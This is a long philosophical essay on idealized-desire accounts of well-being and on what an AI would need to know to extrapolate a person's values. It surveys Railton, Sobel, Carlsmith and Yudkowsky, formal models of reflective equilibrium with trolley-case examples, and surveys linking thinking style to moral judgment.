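Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines turning an ordinary person, A, into A+ by giving him "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about himself and his circumstances. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

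Railton also thought that a person's good must be able to engage that person. In a passage from another 1986 paper, which Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, quotes, he called it "intolerably alienated" to suppose that something could be good for a person who would find nothing compelling or attractive in it, even if he were rational and aware. Combined with the description of A+, this requirement leads to a simple form of the objection:

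1. Something is good for a person only if it could engage that person.
2. A self with far greater powers of thought and imagination may want things for the person that could never engage him as he is.
3. Therefore, what such a self wants for a person may not be good for him.

The claim about greater powers concerns reasoning style, because such powers would change what a person notices and what persuades him. Lonnie's case does not support that claim, because he lacks only information about dehydration, which a doctor could explain to him in a minute.

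Loeb (1995) argues that Railton's idealization undermines his internalism, the view that a person's good has to be tied to that person's own motives. Railton could respond by pointing to the words "rational and aware" in his requirement, since A+, the idealized version of A, is both. But if it is enough for A+ to be engaged, the requirement no longer protects A from whatever A+ might come to want.

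Fanciullo thinks the usual reading of the requirement is too strict. On that reading, a thing is good for a person only if the person values it. But infants and cats don't seem able to value anything, and some things are surely good for them. Fanciullo requires only that the person have some positive feeling connected with the thing. This makes the objection easier to answer. If an idealized Ben concludes that the real Ben should drive his neighbour to hospital, the real Ben may reject the argument and still be glad to see the neighbour safe.

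Railton recognizes that idealizing people might change what they want. He has A+, the idealized version of A, advise A because the two may want quite different things, but he concedes that A+ may be unable to set his own desires aside. Railton treats this as a measurement problem, like a survey altering the preferences it is meant to record. The comparison assumes that A had definite interests before the idealization, so it fails on any question where he had none.

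In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) holds that the informed self can't want Ben to have a desire that would be irrational for him, so its wishes for him depend on what information it could reliably convey to him. What anyone can convey to Ben depends on what he finds convincing. An AI that followed Shemmer's rule would therefore need to know the real Ben's reasoning style, even if the idealized Ben no longer reasoned that way at all.

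### Different presentations and different lives

Even an idealization that adds only facts has to present them in some way. Richard Brandt proposed that a thing is good if a person would desire it after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes this as a process in which people repeatedly and vividly call to mind the facts that could affect their desires. Velleman objects that the same fact can move a person differently depending on whether they represent it as, for instance, a number, a picture or a story.

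The argument's premises are that the form in which people encounter a fact affects what it motivates them to do, and that no form is neutral. It follows that there may be no single set of desires that someone would have after facing the facts. The premise about motivation concerns reasoning style. Two people can read every number in the same table, and only one may feel that it calls for action. A defender of Brandt could present every fact in every form, but would still have to choose an order and decide how much time to give each version.

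David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To say which life would be best for Ana, her idealized self has to compare the lives open to her, which means appreciating what each would be like. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel writes that the limitations the idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". In outline:

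1. To rank possible lives, an idealized self has to appreciate all of them from one point of view.
2. A person can appreciate some lives only while they have limits that would stop them from appreciating others.
3. Therefore, no single point of view is good enough to rank them all.

The premise about limits covers ways of thinking as well as gaps in knowledge. Ana might become a nun whose faith rests on not asking for proof, or a scientist who asks for proof of everything. She could live one life and then the other, but she would have to compare them as a believer, as a skeptic, or as someone who was no longer quite either. Making her forget the first life before she began the second would only postpone the problem until she remembered both.

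Many moral questions require less than this. To decide about Saturday, Ana doesn't need to know what it would be like to lead every life open to her. Sobel's argument is stronger against a proposal that extrapolates her for decades, because she could then have lived any of many different lives before answering the question.

Rosati (1995) asks whether we can evaluate our options except from within the standpoints of the lives they offer us. According to *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997), Rosati argues that the judgments of our fully informed selves lack authority for us. Her argument needs two premises. The first is that nobody could take in so much information without changing in character and concerns. The second is that a changed self has authority over someone only if that person has reason to accept the changes, which being fully informed doesn't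 guarantee. Reasoning style enters through the first premise. The fully informed Ana is a different person in the sense that matters because she judges by standards that Ana never adopted.

Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals, and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. An idealization that lowers Ben's 90% threshold then respects his ideal if it is to keep an open mind, but goes against it if it is to be steadfast. On this reply, an AI would have to know both Ben's reasoning style and what he thinks of it.

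### Galaxy Joe

Joe Carlsmith made a broader case in 2021, five years before his essay on human-like philosophy. He was criticizing a view he had been inclined to accept, that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value.

Carlsmith compares humans with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot for its goals. Engineers could make Clippy far cleverer and then check that the slot's contents hadn't changed. Humans have no such slot, and our beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together. Idealizing is meant to make them coherent, but if a person's values are defined as whatever the process produces, nobody can check whether the process preserved them. Under the split assumption, people are rather like Clippy, with a list of weights in the slot.

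Carlsmith then imagines giving himself full information, which might require a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows ordinary Joe an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He still has to decide whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become something alien.

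The same doubt arises about ordinary persuasion. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too might call its effect brainwashing, though she would call it insight after reading it. One possible test for brainwashing is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything, as a gifted orator might. But people also grow attached to whatever town they grow up in, and we don't usually call this brainwashing. The novel might not count as brainwashing by this test, because its method works only with that particular message, but she might still wonder whether to read it.

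Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right idealization. One is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, since someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But it doesn't settle how to weigh a simple principle against a persistent intuition that conflicts with it, and it doesn't rule out path dependence. The procedure could also require vivid imagination, empathy or calm, but each of these additions is a value judgment. The facts alone don't establish that calm reflection is better than impassioned reflection.

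Another way is to use whatever procedure Ben now favours, but he may be torn about procedures too. Even if he isn't, it is unclear why his opinions about how to reflect should overrule the rest of his values. If he learned that his favourite procedure would leave him indifferent to promises, he might reasonably count that against the procedure. Some people would also favour procedures that made their present mistakes permanent.

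The remaining option is to use the procedure Ben would favour after idealization. This is circular, because designers have to know how to idealize Ben before they can consult the idealized Ben. His approval of the process that made him would do little to justify it, since a brainwashed Ben could approve of his brainwashing. Extra checks have no natural stopping point. If ten copies of Ben spent a thousand years reviewing each step, one could still ask why not a hundred copies or a billion years.

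Carlsmith allows that many idealization procedures may reach similar conclusions, or at least agree in ruling some things out, since few plausible versions of him would devote their lives to eating bricks. But he doubts that what any imagined self values settles what he should value. He treats these selves as possible advisers, and thinks it is up to him, even now, how far to defer to them. If he is right, an AI can work out what various possible versions of Ben would want, but it can't determine from this which version Ben ought to follow.

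### Why anyone should idealize

In 2005 David Enoch asked a more basic question. If a person's attitudes are what make things valuable, why should we improve those attitudes before consulting them? Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes Enoch's example of a watch. We keep the batteries charged because we want the watch to track the time. If the time were whatever the watch read, charging the batteries would make it no more accurate. Likewise, improving Ben's thinking makes sense if there is a truth about value for him to track, but the views Enoch attacks deny that any such truth exists independently of people's attitudes.

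Enoch concludes that these views face a dilemma. There is a natural reason to use people's actual desires, but doing so gives the wrong answers in cases like Lonnie's. Idealized desires give better answers, but the only good reasons for using them assume that the right answers don't depend on those desires.

Sobel replies that idealizing gives people a more accurate idea of what their options are like. To find out which ice cream somebody likes best, a tester might vary the order of the flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and have them cleanse their palate between flavours. The tester can do this without assuming that any flavour is the right answer. Enoch disputes Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

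Sobel's reply works for giving a person more information, but it gives much less support to changing how the person reasons. Cleansing Ben's palate helps him taste the ice cream, while giving him a new palate changes what he likes. Similarly, Ben understands his choice on Saturday better if he is told how much pain his neighbour is in, but he learns nothing about that choice from having his threshold lowered from 90% to 60%. On Sobel's rationale, an idealization may change Ben's thinking only as far as he needs the change to take in the information.

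### Errors, wishes and small steps

Some habits of thought are mistakes by their owner's own standards. One of Carlsmith's characters, Francene, prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and keeps paying to swap one holiday for the next. Once she notices the cost, she would rather give up her circular preferences. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if he hated Steve less. An idealization that removes these habits doesn't alienate Francene or Fred, because they already hold standards by which those habits are mistakes.

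A change that also gives the person a new standard is harder to judge. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, observes that gaining a value can feel like coming to "get" something. When she came to like Rothko's paintings, they seemed to her to have always had a depth she had been unable to see. So we shouldn't treat every unforeseen change as a loss of self. But the convert to egoism would describe the novel in much the same way. Kirwin can distinguish the two cases in principle, because she thinks that value is out in the world for people to discover. Someone who rejects that view can't appeal to a hidden value that the convert has missed.

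Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal addresses this objection by requiring that people's volition be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Under this rule, a person's volition includes only the desires and aspects of personality that the person would want included. The AI would check whether Fred wants a desire included before working out the rest of his volition. If Ben wants his stubbornness to count, the AI keeps it, so he can't complain that the AI has replaced him with a different person.

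The clause's meaning depends heavily on "would want". If this refers to what Ben wants today, the AI preserves his mistakes. If it refers to what an extrapolated Ben would want, the AI has to extrapolate him before it knows how he wishes to be extrapolated. Yudkowsky expected a rough starting procedure to improve itself, but its first version would still have to handle Ben's reasoning style somehow.

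Yudkowsky uses *distance* partly to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to their present self. Fred would readily agree with his volition at a short distance once he heard the explanation, but at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible, as ordinary Joe finds galaxy Joe's. Yudkowsky interprets "thought faster" to include thinking smarter, even with more neurons, and accepts that this can add distance.

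Yudkowsky suggests giving distant selves more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they will place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. This may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying it. The rule answers only part of Carlsmith's worry, because galaxy Joe's message about the puppies is a warning, and the rule still gives weight to warnings. Before finishing the paper, Yudkowsky also came to doubt that such rules belonged in the starting design.

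Another reply is that idealization can proceed in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. Ben never has to trust a vastly more intelligent stranger, only someone slightly better informed or better rested than he is. Railton suggested something similar in a footnote. He wrote that we have fairly definite ideas about how people's desires would respond to limited changes in belief, and that many limited changes can add up to a large one. He added that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he called a big "if". Carlsmith considers it reasonable to defer to a process of small steps.

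Even if a reasoner approves every change to how he reasons, his approval may not determine how he ends up reasoning. Suppose Ben approves any change of up to two points in his threshold. Fifteen two-point steps down take him from 90% to 60%, where he reasons as Ana does. Five steps up take him to 100%, where he revises his view only for an argument he finds completely convincing. In both sequences, each version of Ben approves the next. The result depends on who proposes the steps, and today's Ben might reject both endpoints if he saw them.

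Designers could require today's Ben to approve the endpoint as well, but this would exclude any improvement he can't yet appreciate. They could instead require a good reason for each step, in which case his current way of judging reasons would affect the endpoint.

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on moral reflection, distinguishes conservative strategies, which protect the convictions a person already has, from open-minded ones. It suggests that people favor different strategies partly because of their intellectual histories and partly because of cognitive style, such as how much they need closure. People considering a change to their own reasoning have to ask whether they would still trust the altered version. If Ana usually answers yes and Ben usually answers no, a series of small changes will alter her reasoning much more than his. Asking this question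 at each step reduces alienation, but it does so by making reasoning style an input every time.

### Trusting a vivid example

Clara trusts vivid examples more than statistics, and thinks she is right to. She sits on a hospital committee that must decide whether staff may restrain confused patients who keep climbing out of bed. According to the figures, for every 1,000 patients, restraint prevents 10 serious falls and causes 100 cases of severe distress. Clara counts a serious fall as 20 times as bad as a case of severe distress. She favours restraint because, on that weighting, it prevents harm equal to 200 cases of distress and causes only 100.

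Then a former patient tells the committee what it was like to wake up tied to a bed. Clara now believes that 500 patients in every 1,000 suffer this kind of distress, and that a fall is only five times as bad. By her estimates, the distress outweighs the harm from falls by 500 to 50.

Her new figure of 500 is an error. One patient's story is poor evidence for the number, and because she wants to know the true one, she would probably accept the correction. With the figure back at 100, she still opposes restraint, by 100 to 50. Her conclusion now depends on the change in her weights, from a ratio of 20 to a ratio of five. She may have overreacted to a moving story. But she may also have learned from it how bad the distress is, which the statistics did not show. On Sobel's account, an idealization should supply that kind of information.

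The committee could hear an equally vivid account from someone who broke a hip in a fall. The two sides are level at a ratio of 10, so Clara will favour restraint again if the second story raises her ratio above 10. But there is no agreed measure of "equally vivid", and Velleman's problem returns. An idealization could instead train Clara to ignore stories and restore her original ratio of 20, though that ratio may also have come from a story, perhaps about her grandmother's fall.

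Caring more about the patients might not make her rely less on stories. Freling (2014) examined people's tendency to prefer anecdotes to more accurate statistics in four studies. High involvement in a decision could weaken this tendency, but it could strengthen it when people also felt highly vulnerable, and emotional engagement appeared to be the main reason.

An AI could tell Clara about these results. She might decide that she shouldn't rely on stories when she is frightened for herself, but keep relying on them at other times. Or she might reply that fear helps her understand what patients go through. The AI could correct her estimate of how many patients suffer even if it didn't know which answer she would give. But to work out what she would conclude about restraint, it would need to know her answer and how much each story moves her.

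## Computer models of reflection and where they end up

Clara heard one story and changed two of her views. In a longer reflection, each change can unsettle other views, and it soon becomes hard to work out by hand which views someone will end up with. Philosophers have written computer programs that run the process to its end. The programs can give thousands of simulated reasoners different starting views and count how many end up agreeing.

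These programs model reflective equilibrium, the method Carlsmith described, in which people adjust their judgments and principles until they fit together. Nelson Goodman had the idea in 1955, and John Rawls later named it and made it famous in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the judgments can be general as well as particular. They count as judgments because the person actually holds them, while principles are candidate descriptions of the person's outlook.

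Critics have long complained that people who start with different views could all follow the method perfectly and still disagree. Neither the critics nor the method's defenders could show much while "fitting together" was only a metaphor.

### Three scores and a loop

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) replaces the metaphor with a formal model. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. These may contain a hidden contradiction, but never both a sentence and its negation. A *theory* is a set of sentences, called principles, that must be consistent with one another given all the arguments. The theory's content is everything that follows from it.

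Three scores, each at most 1, measure how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

account = 1 − (m / N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1) / q)²

faithfulness = 1 − (d / N)²

N is the number of sentences in the topic, not counting negations. The misfit, m, goes up by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but the person has no view on. A theory has p principles and q sentences in its content, and it scores well when p is small and q is large. The number of starting commitments that the person has since dropped or denied is d. Adding new commitments does not increase d.

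The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

The coefficients a, s and f measure how much a person cares about having a theory that fits, having a simple theory, and keeping the views they started with. They are settings for reasoning style and don't measure how much a promise or a life counts. They add up to 1, so any two determine the third.

The program then alternates between two steps. It holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z, then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. It breaks ties at random and stops when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and his co-authors prove that it always stops. There are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, and the program can never return to one it has left because every change raises Z.

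### The same starting views, different conclusions

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences adapted from Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on trolley cases:

- *Judge*: A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- *Switch*: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
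- *Bridge*: A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
- *No Killing*: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

*No Killing* implies *Judge* and *Bridge* but contradicts *Switch*. Suppose Dana and Eli both initially accept *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge* and have no view on *No Killing*. Dana's coefficients for account, systematicity and faithfulness are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Eli's are 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, so he cares much less than Dana about simplicity and much more about keeping his starting views.

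Only two theories are worth considering at the first step. One is *No Killing* by itself, which has a systematicity of 1 because it is a single principle. It contradicts *Switch* and implies one sentence, itself, on which Dana and Eli have no view, so its account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. The other theory lists the three verdicts as principles. *Switch* implies that *No Killing* is false, so this theory has four sentences in its content. Its account is 1 − (0.3/4)², or 0.994, and its systematicity is 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75. Faithfulness is 1 in both cases because nobody has changed any commitments yet.

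*No Killing* wins for Dana by 0.942 to 0.909, while the three verdicts win for Eli by 0.972 to 0.951. Dana then brings her commitments into line by accepting *No Killing* and rejecting *Switch*, which lowers her faithfulness to 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375. Eli keeps his three verdicts and adds that *No Killing* is false. Another round changes nothing for either of them, so both stop.

| Endpoint | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z for Dana | Z for Eli |
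|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No Killing*, without *Switch* | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.9725 |
| The three verdicts | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 | 0.975 |

Dana now thinks the bystander must leave the trolley alone, and Eli thinks the bystander may divert it. Neither could improve on their position, as measured by their own coefficients. As with Ana and Ben, a model without style settings would predict the same view for both, but two numbers per person are enough to predict their actual views.

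An AI wouldn't need to know those numbers exactly. In this example, anyone whose coefficient for systematicity is more than 0.4 times their coefficient for account will choose *No Killing* at the first step, and anyone below that ratio will choose the three verdicts. More generally, Beisbart and his co-authors prove that if several sets of coefficients take a reasoner through the same steps without any ties, so does any average of those sets. A rough measurement would therefore be enough for most people, though not for those close to a boundary.

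A third reasoner, Fay, has coefficients of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. She falls below the ratio, chooses the three verdicts and stops with a score of 0.95. Dana's endpoint would have given her 0.9875, but she never reaches it because she revises her theory and her commitments in turn, and changing either one alone would lower her score. It is unclear whether what Fay would want after reflection is the endpoint her thinking actually reaches or the one that is better by her own standards, so anyone who specifies an idealization would have to decide. Beisbart and his co-authors lean towards the second but leave the question open.

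Fay's problem is fairly uncommon in the model. In 500 runs on a seven-sentence topic with random starting commitments, 95% of endpoints had the highest score available. In another 500 runs, which used four fixed sets of starting commitments and random coefficients, 88% of endpoints did. Beisbart and colleagues report how good those endpoints were, but not how often changing the coefficients led to a different one.

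### How often simulated reasoners agree

Freivogel ran the model on a much larger scale, with 13,000 random topics of seven sentences each and two random sets of starting commitments per topic, for 26,000 setups. Every reasoner had Dana's coefficients. He counted only endpoints that had the highest available score and in which the theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else. The program reached at least one such endpoint in 13,621 setups.

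Of these, 10,440 (77%) had only one such endpoint. The other 23% show limited path dependence, since the same reasoner can reach different endpoints only through a random choice between equally good options. In one example from the 2021 paper, a reasoner starts with five commitments. One principle explains three of them and contradicts a fourth, and a rival principle does equally well with a different three. Chance decides which principle the reasoner ends up with. The order in which someone hears the arguments can't matter in this model, because every argument is available from the beginning.

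Agreement between reasoners with different starting commitments was much rarer. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each reasoner had exactly one endpoint, 648 (27%) had the same endpoint. Reflection did bring reasoners closer in a weaker sense, raising the share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction from 7% to 31%. Freivogel attributes this to the demand for systematicity, since it rules out most theories.

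He also tried every possible set of starting commitments on 30 topics, 2,186 sets for each. Typically, about 870 of these sets led to an endpoint that met his conditions, but they reached only about 22 different endpoints, so people who start with different commitments often finish in the same place. Yet on all 30 topics, every sentence was accepted at one endpoint and rejected at another, so reflection did not settle any question for everyone.

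Freivogel's simulations can't show that starting views matter more than coefficients, because the two reasoners in each pair always had the same coefficients, unlike Dana and Eli. He repeated the simulations with four other sets of coefficients, each time giving everyone the same set. Pairs reached the same endpoint 34% of the time when systematicity had the largest coefficient, at 0.55, and only 15% of the time with Eli's coefficients. So the coefficients affect how much of an initial disagreement survives, even when everybody shares them. His starting commitments were also random. People who grew up in the same society would have more in common, and he found that similar starting points tended to produce similar endpoints.

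*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) later covered 576,000 setups with 36 sets of coefficients and four versions of the model. The results depended so much on details such as the coefficients and the number of sentences that the report draws no general conclusion about how well any version performs. In two versions, the penalty for a misfit grows in proportion to its size instead of its square. The best endpoint in these versions keeps every starting commitment if faithfulness counts for more than account. If account counts for more, the best endpoint always has a theory that fits the commitments perfectly, even if this means abandoning some of the starting ones. Two people could therefore have almost identical coefficients, yet only one of them would ever give up a conviction for the sake of a theory.

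### Meeting cases one at a time

People don't have all the cases in front of them when they start thinking. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a rival model in which ten reasoners meet cases one by one. Each case has five yes-or-no features. A reasoner's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far a case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. Some cases also come with an intuition to accept or reject them.

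Suppose someone believes that we should maximize average well-being, and then hears an argument that eugenics would do so. If her intuition rejects eugenics, she can change her principle, apply it less broadly, suppress the intuition, or put the case aside for later. In the model, style settings also make some reasoners "rule-changers", who nearly always move the central case, and others "tolerance-changers", who nearly always adjust the tolerance. A reasoner never reconsiders a case she has accepted or rejected, and later changes to the rule have to respect that decision, so the order of the cases can affect where she ends up.

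When the ten started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped them agree more than anything else did. Averaged over the other conditions, the worst result with a shared starting rule was better than the best result without one. A shared starting rule also made the final rules more similar than a shared order of cases did.

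Style still mattered among reasoners who started with the same rule. Groups of tolerance-changers ended up with fewer different equilibria than groups of rule-changers, because there are fewer ways to adjust a tolerance than to move a central case. Having more intuitions made every group diverge more, since each conflict was another chance to choose differently. The groups came close to full agreement only when their members shared a starting rule, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of the features, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this combination very unlikely in real life. They suspect that people in real communities reach agreement by talking to each other, which the reasoners in their model can't do.

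Much of the divergence in this model comes from chance. A rule-changer with two equally small changes available may pick one at random, and even a committed rule-changer occasionally does something else, so two reasoners with identical settings can diverge. When a real person makes such a choice, something about that person presumably decides it. The model's random choice could equally represent a stable habit, which a longer list of settings could include, or whichever memory happened to come to mind. To predict the effect of that memory, an AI might have to simulate a good deal of the person.

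### What the programmers decide in advance

None of these programs directly compares personal weights with reasoning style. In the 2021 model, all commitments are equally firm, so Dana can't be surer about *Bridge* than about *Switch*. The programmers left such differences out to keep the model simple, and say they would be easy to add. Without them, the model has settings for reasoning style but no weights for particular considerations, so its results can't show which of the two explains more of people's disagreements.

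The programmers also supply the arguments, which strongly affect the results. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, ran a version of the model 70,000 times to find out when people with different moral doctrines would accept the same political conception of justice. He gave everyone the same coefficients and varied the logical connections between four doctrines and the conception. Reasoners accepted the conception 74.5% of the time when all four doctrines implied it, and never when none of the doctrines had any connection to it.

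This result supports the split assumption if everyone has the same arguments to work with, because the AI could then include those arguments in the shared reasoning. But people have to think of arguments or hear them from others. If Eli had never thought of *No Killing*, he would have had no reason to reject it, and Dana could not have adopted it. The arguments in these models are also all valid, and every reasoner recognizes this. Nobody finds one 75% convincing, as Ana and Ben did, so the models provide no evidence about differences in argument sensitivity.

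Larger models would be hard to run. With seven sentences, a reasoner has 2,187 possible sets of commitments to consider, including the empty set. With a hundred sentences, which Freivogel thinks a realistic problem could easily involve, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Lohse's version can handle more sentences because it changes only one at a time, which is also closer to how people think.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, criticize the existing models for using very simple sets of beliefs and usually leaving out learning. Their alternative repeatedly picks a question and has a language model answer it again in light of its current answers to all the others. Nobody has to write down the arguments, because the language model's probabilities determine how well the answers fit together. But the theory assumes that the order in which the language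 model takes in its answers makes no difference, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true. The procedure is also meant to find accurate answers, so it would need something more to find the answers that Dana in particular would reach.

Dana also finishes with the same coefficients she started with. Someone who had given up a firm conviction for a simple principle might come to trust simple principles less, or might like the result and look for more of them. A programmer could easily add a rule for either reaction that changes the coefficients after each revision, turning this fixed-style model into an updating one. The two rules could lead Dana to different endpoints on the next topic she considered, and choosing between them would require observations of people changing their minds.

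## Surveys linking thinking style to moral judgment

Psychologists rarely get to watch people give up a moral conviction, so most of their evidence about reasoning style comes from surveys. They give people reasoning puzzles or a questionnaire about how they think, ask them to judge some moral cases, and check whether the answers are correlated. These surveys can show whether real people who think differently also judge differently. The computer models can't show this, because their programmers chose each simulated person's settings. But the surveys can't show how Dana would react to abandoning a belief.

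### Measuring how people think

The most widely used measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Because each problem has a tempting wrong answer, psychologists take the score as a measure of *cognitive reflection*, the tendency to check and override a first intuitive answer.

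Belief-bias puzzles do something similar with logic. All flowers have petals, and roses have petals. Does it follow that roses are flowers? It doesn't, though many people say yes because they know roses are flowers.

Other measures are self-reports. *Need for cognition* is how much someone enjoys thinking, for instance whether they would like a life full of puzzles. *Faith in intuition* is how much they trust their gut feelings. *Actively open-minded thinking* is a willingness to look for evidence against a conclusion one favours and to weigh it fairly. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015) measured it in *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* by asking people whether it is good to question their initial conclusions. Of these traits, actively open-minded thinking comes closest to the threshold that separated Ana from Ben, since a person who gives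 opposing evidence too little weight will rarely revise a view. But none of these measures records how much a particular argument changes someone's view, so they capture argument sensitivity only indirectly.

Psychologists report how closely two measures are related as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.3, for example, accounts for only 9% of the variation.

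Flores suggested that style settings come in packages, so an AI could guess many of them from a few. The correlations between these measures give that idea mixed support. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, found that belief-bias scores correlated 0.43 with actively open-minded thinking, which means the two measures share 18% of their variation. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated −0.02 with open-mindedness, and only 0.08 with need for cognition in another of their samples. People who do well on that test may therefore not be especially inclined to enjoy thinking or to consider opposing views.

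### Sacrificial dilemmas and the dual-process theory

Most of the moral cases in these surveys are *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which somebody can prevent a large harm by causing a smaller one, as in the two trolley cases, *Switch* and *Bridge*. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the theory that the right action is whichever produces the most well-being. They call rejecting it "deontological", after theories on which some actions are wrong even when they would have the best results.

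These labels describe answers, and people can reach the same answer for many reasons. The psychologist Paul Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, compares the choice to one between a house and an apartment. People may choose the apartment for its price or location, and nobody assumes they are following a principle of "apartmentness".

Joshua Greene's *dual-process theory* is the most influential account of how people arrive at the two answers. It holds that the thought of harming someone triggers a quick, automatic emotional response, which leads people to reject the sacrifice, while slower, deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits leads them to accept it. The theory therefore predicts that people who think more reflectively will accept more sacrifices. If the prediction is right, a person's reasoning style partly determines how much outcomes count for them, and an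 AI could not treat the two as independent.

The philosopher Guy Kahane, replying to Conway, asks what the deliberate reasoning is supposed to consist of. It takes little effort to see that five is more than one. If the effort goes into overriding a strong feeling, it has no special connection with the greater good, because someone might make the same effort to suppress an urge to help and walk away from a train wreck.

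People with psychopathic traits also tend to accept sacrificing one person to save others, but they may do so because they mind harming the victim less. A survey that counts only how many sacrifices someone accepts can't distinguish less reluctance to harm from more concern for saving people.

### Separating concern for outcomes from aversion to harm

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced *process dissociation*, a way to separate concern for outcomes from aversion to harm. They wrote their dilemmas in pairs. In one version of a dilemma, torturing a man would reveal where he has hidden bombs that will kill people, so concern for outcomes favours the torture and aversion to harm opposes it. In the other version, the bombs contain only paint, so both concerns oppose the torture.

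The method assumes that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm leads the person to reject the action with probability D. Otherwise the person accepts it. The chance of rejecting torture is then U + (1 − U) × D in the paint case and (1 − U) × D in the lethal one. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves U, which gives

U = P(harm rejected when both concerns oppose it) − P(harm rejected when only harm aversion does)

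D = P(harm rejected when only harm aversion does) / (1 − U)

Suppose Gita rejects the harmful action in 90% of the cases like the paint bombs and 50% of the cases like the lethal ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Hugo rejects harm in half the cases of each kind, so his U is 0 and his D is 0.5. A conventional survey, which includes only cases like the lethal bombs, would give them the same score. But Gita hates harming people and also cares a good deal about what the harm achieves, while Hugo's answers don't depend on what it achieves.

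In terms of the split assumption, U and D look like personal weights, and the puzzle and questionnaire scores look like style settings. The surveys therefore test whether the style settings correlate with the weights.

The formulas work only if U is the same in both kinds of case, which is doubtful because saving lives is a much stronger consideration than avoiding paint. In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) criticize the same assumption in a later version of the method, which adds a parameter for a general reluctance to act. They let participants skip dilemmas they couldn't decide, which provided enough information to estimate the concerns separately for each kind of case. The best-fitting model then had eight parameters, compared with four in the simpler model.

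Gita's estimates depend heavily on this assumption. If her concern for outcomes can differ between the paint and the lethal cases, her 90% and 50% fit any D from 0.5 to 0.9. In the lethal cases, outcomes never settle her answer if D is 0.5, but they settle it 44% of the time if D is 0.9. We can't tell from her answers alone which value is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this problem.

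### How strong the links are

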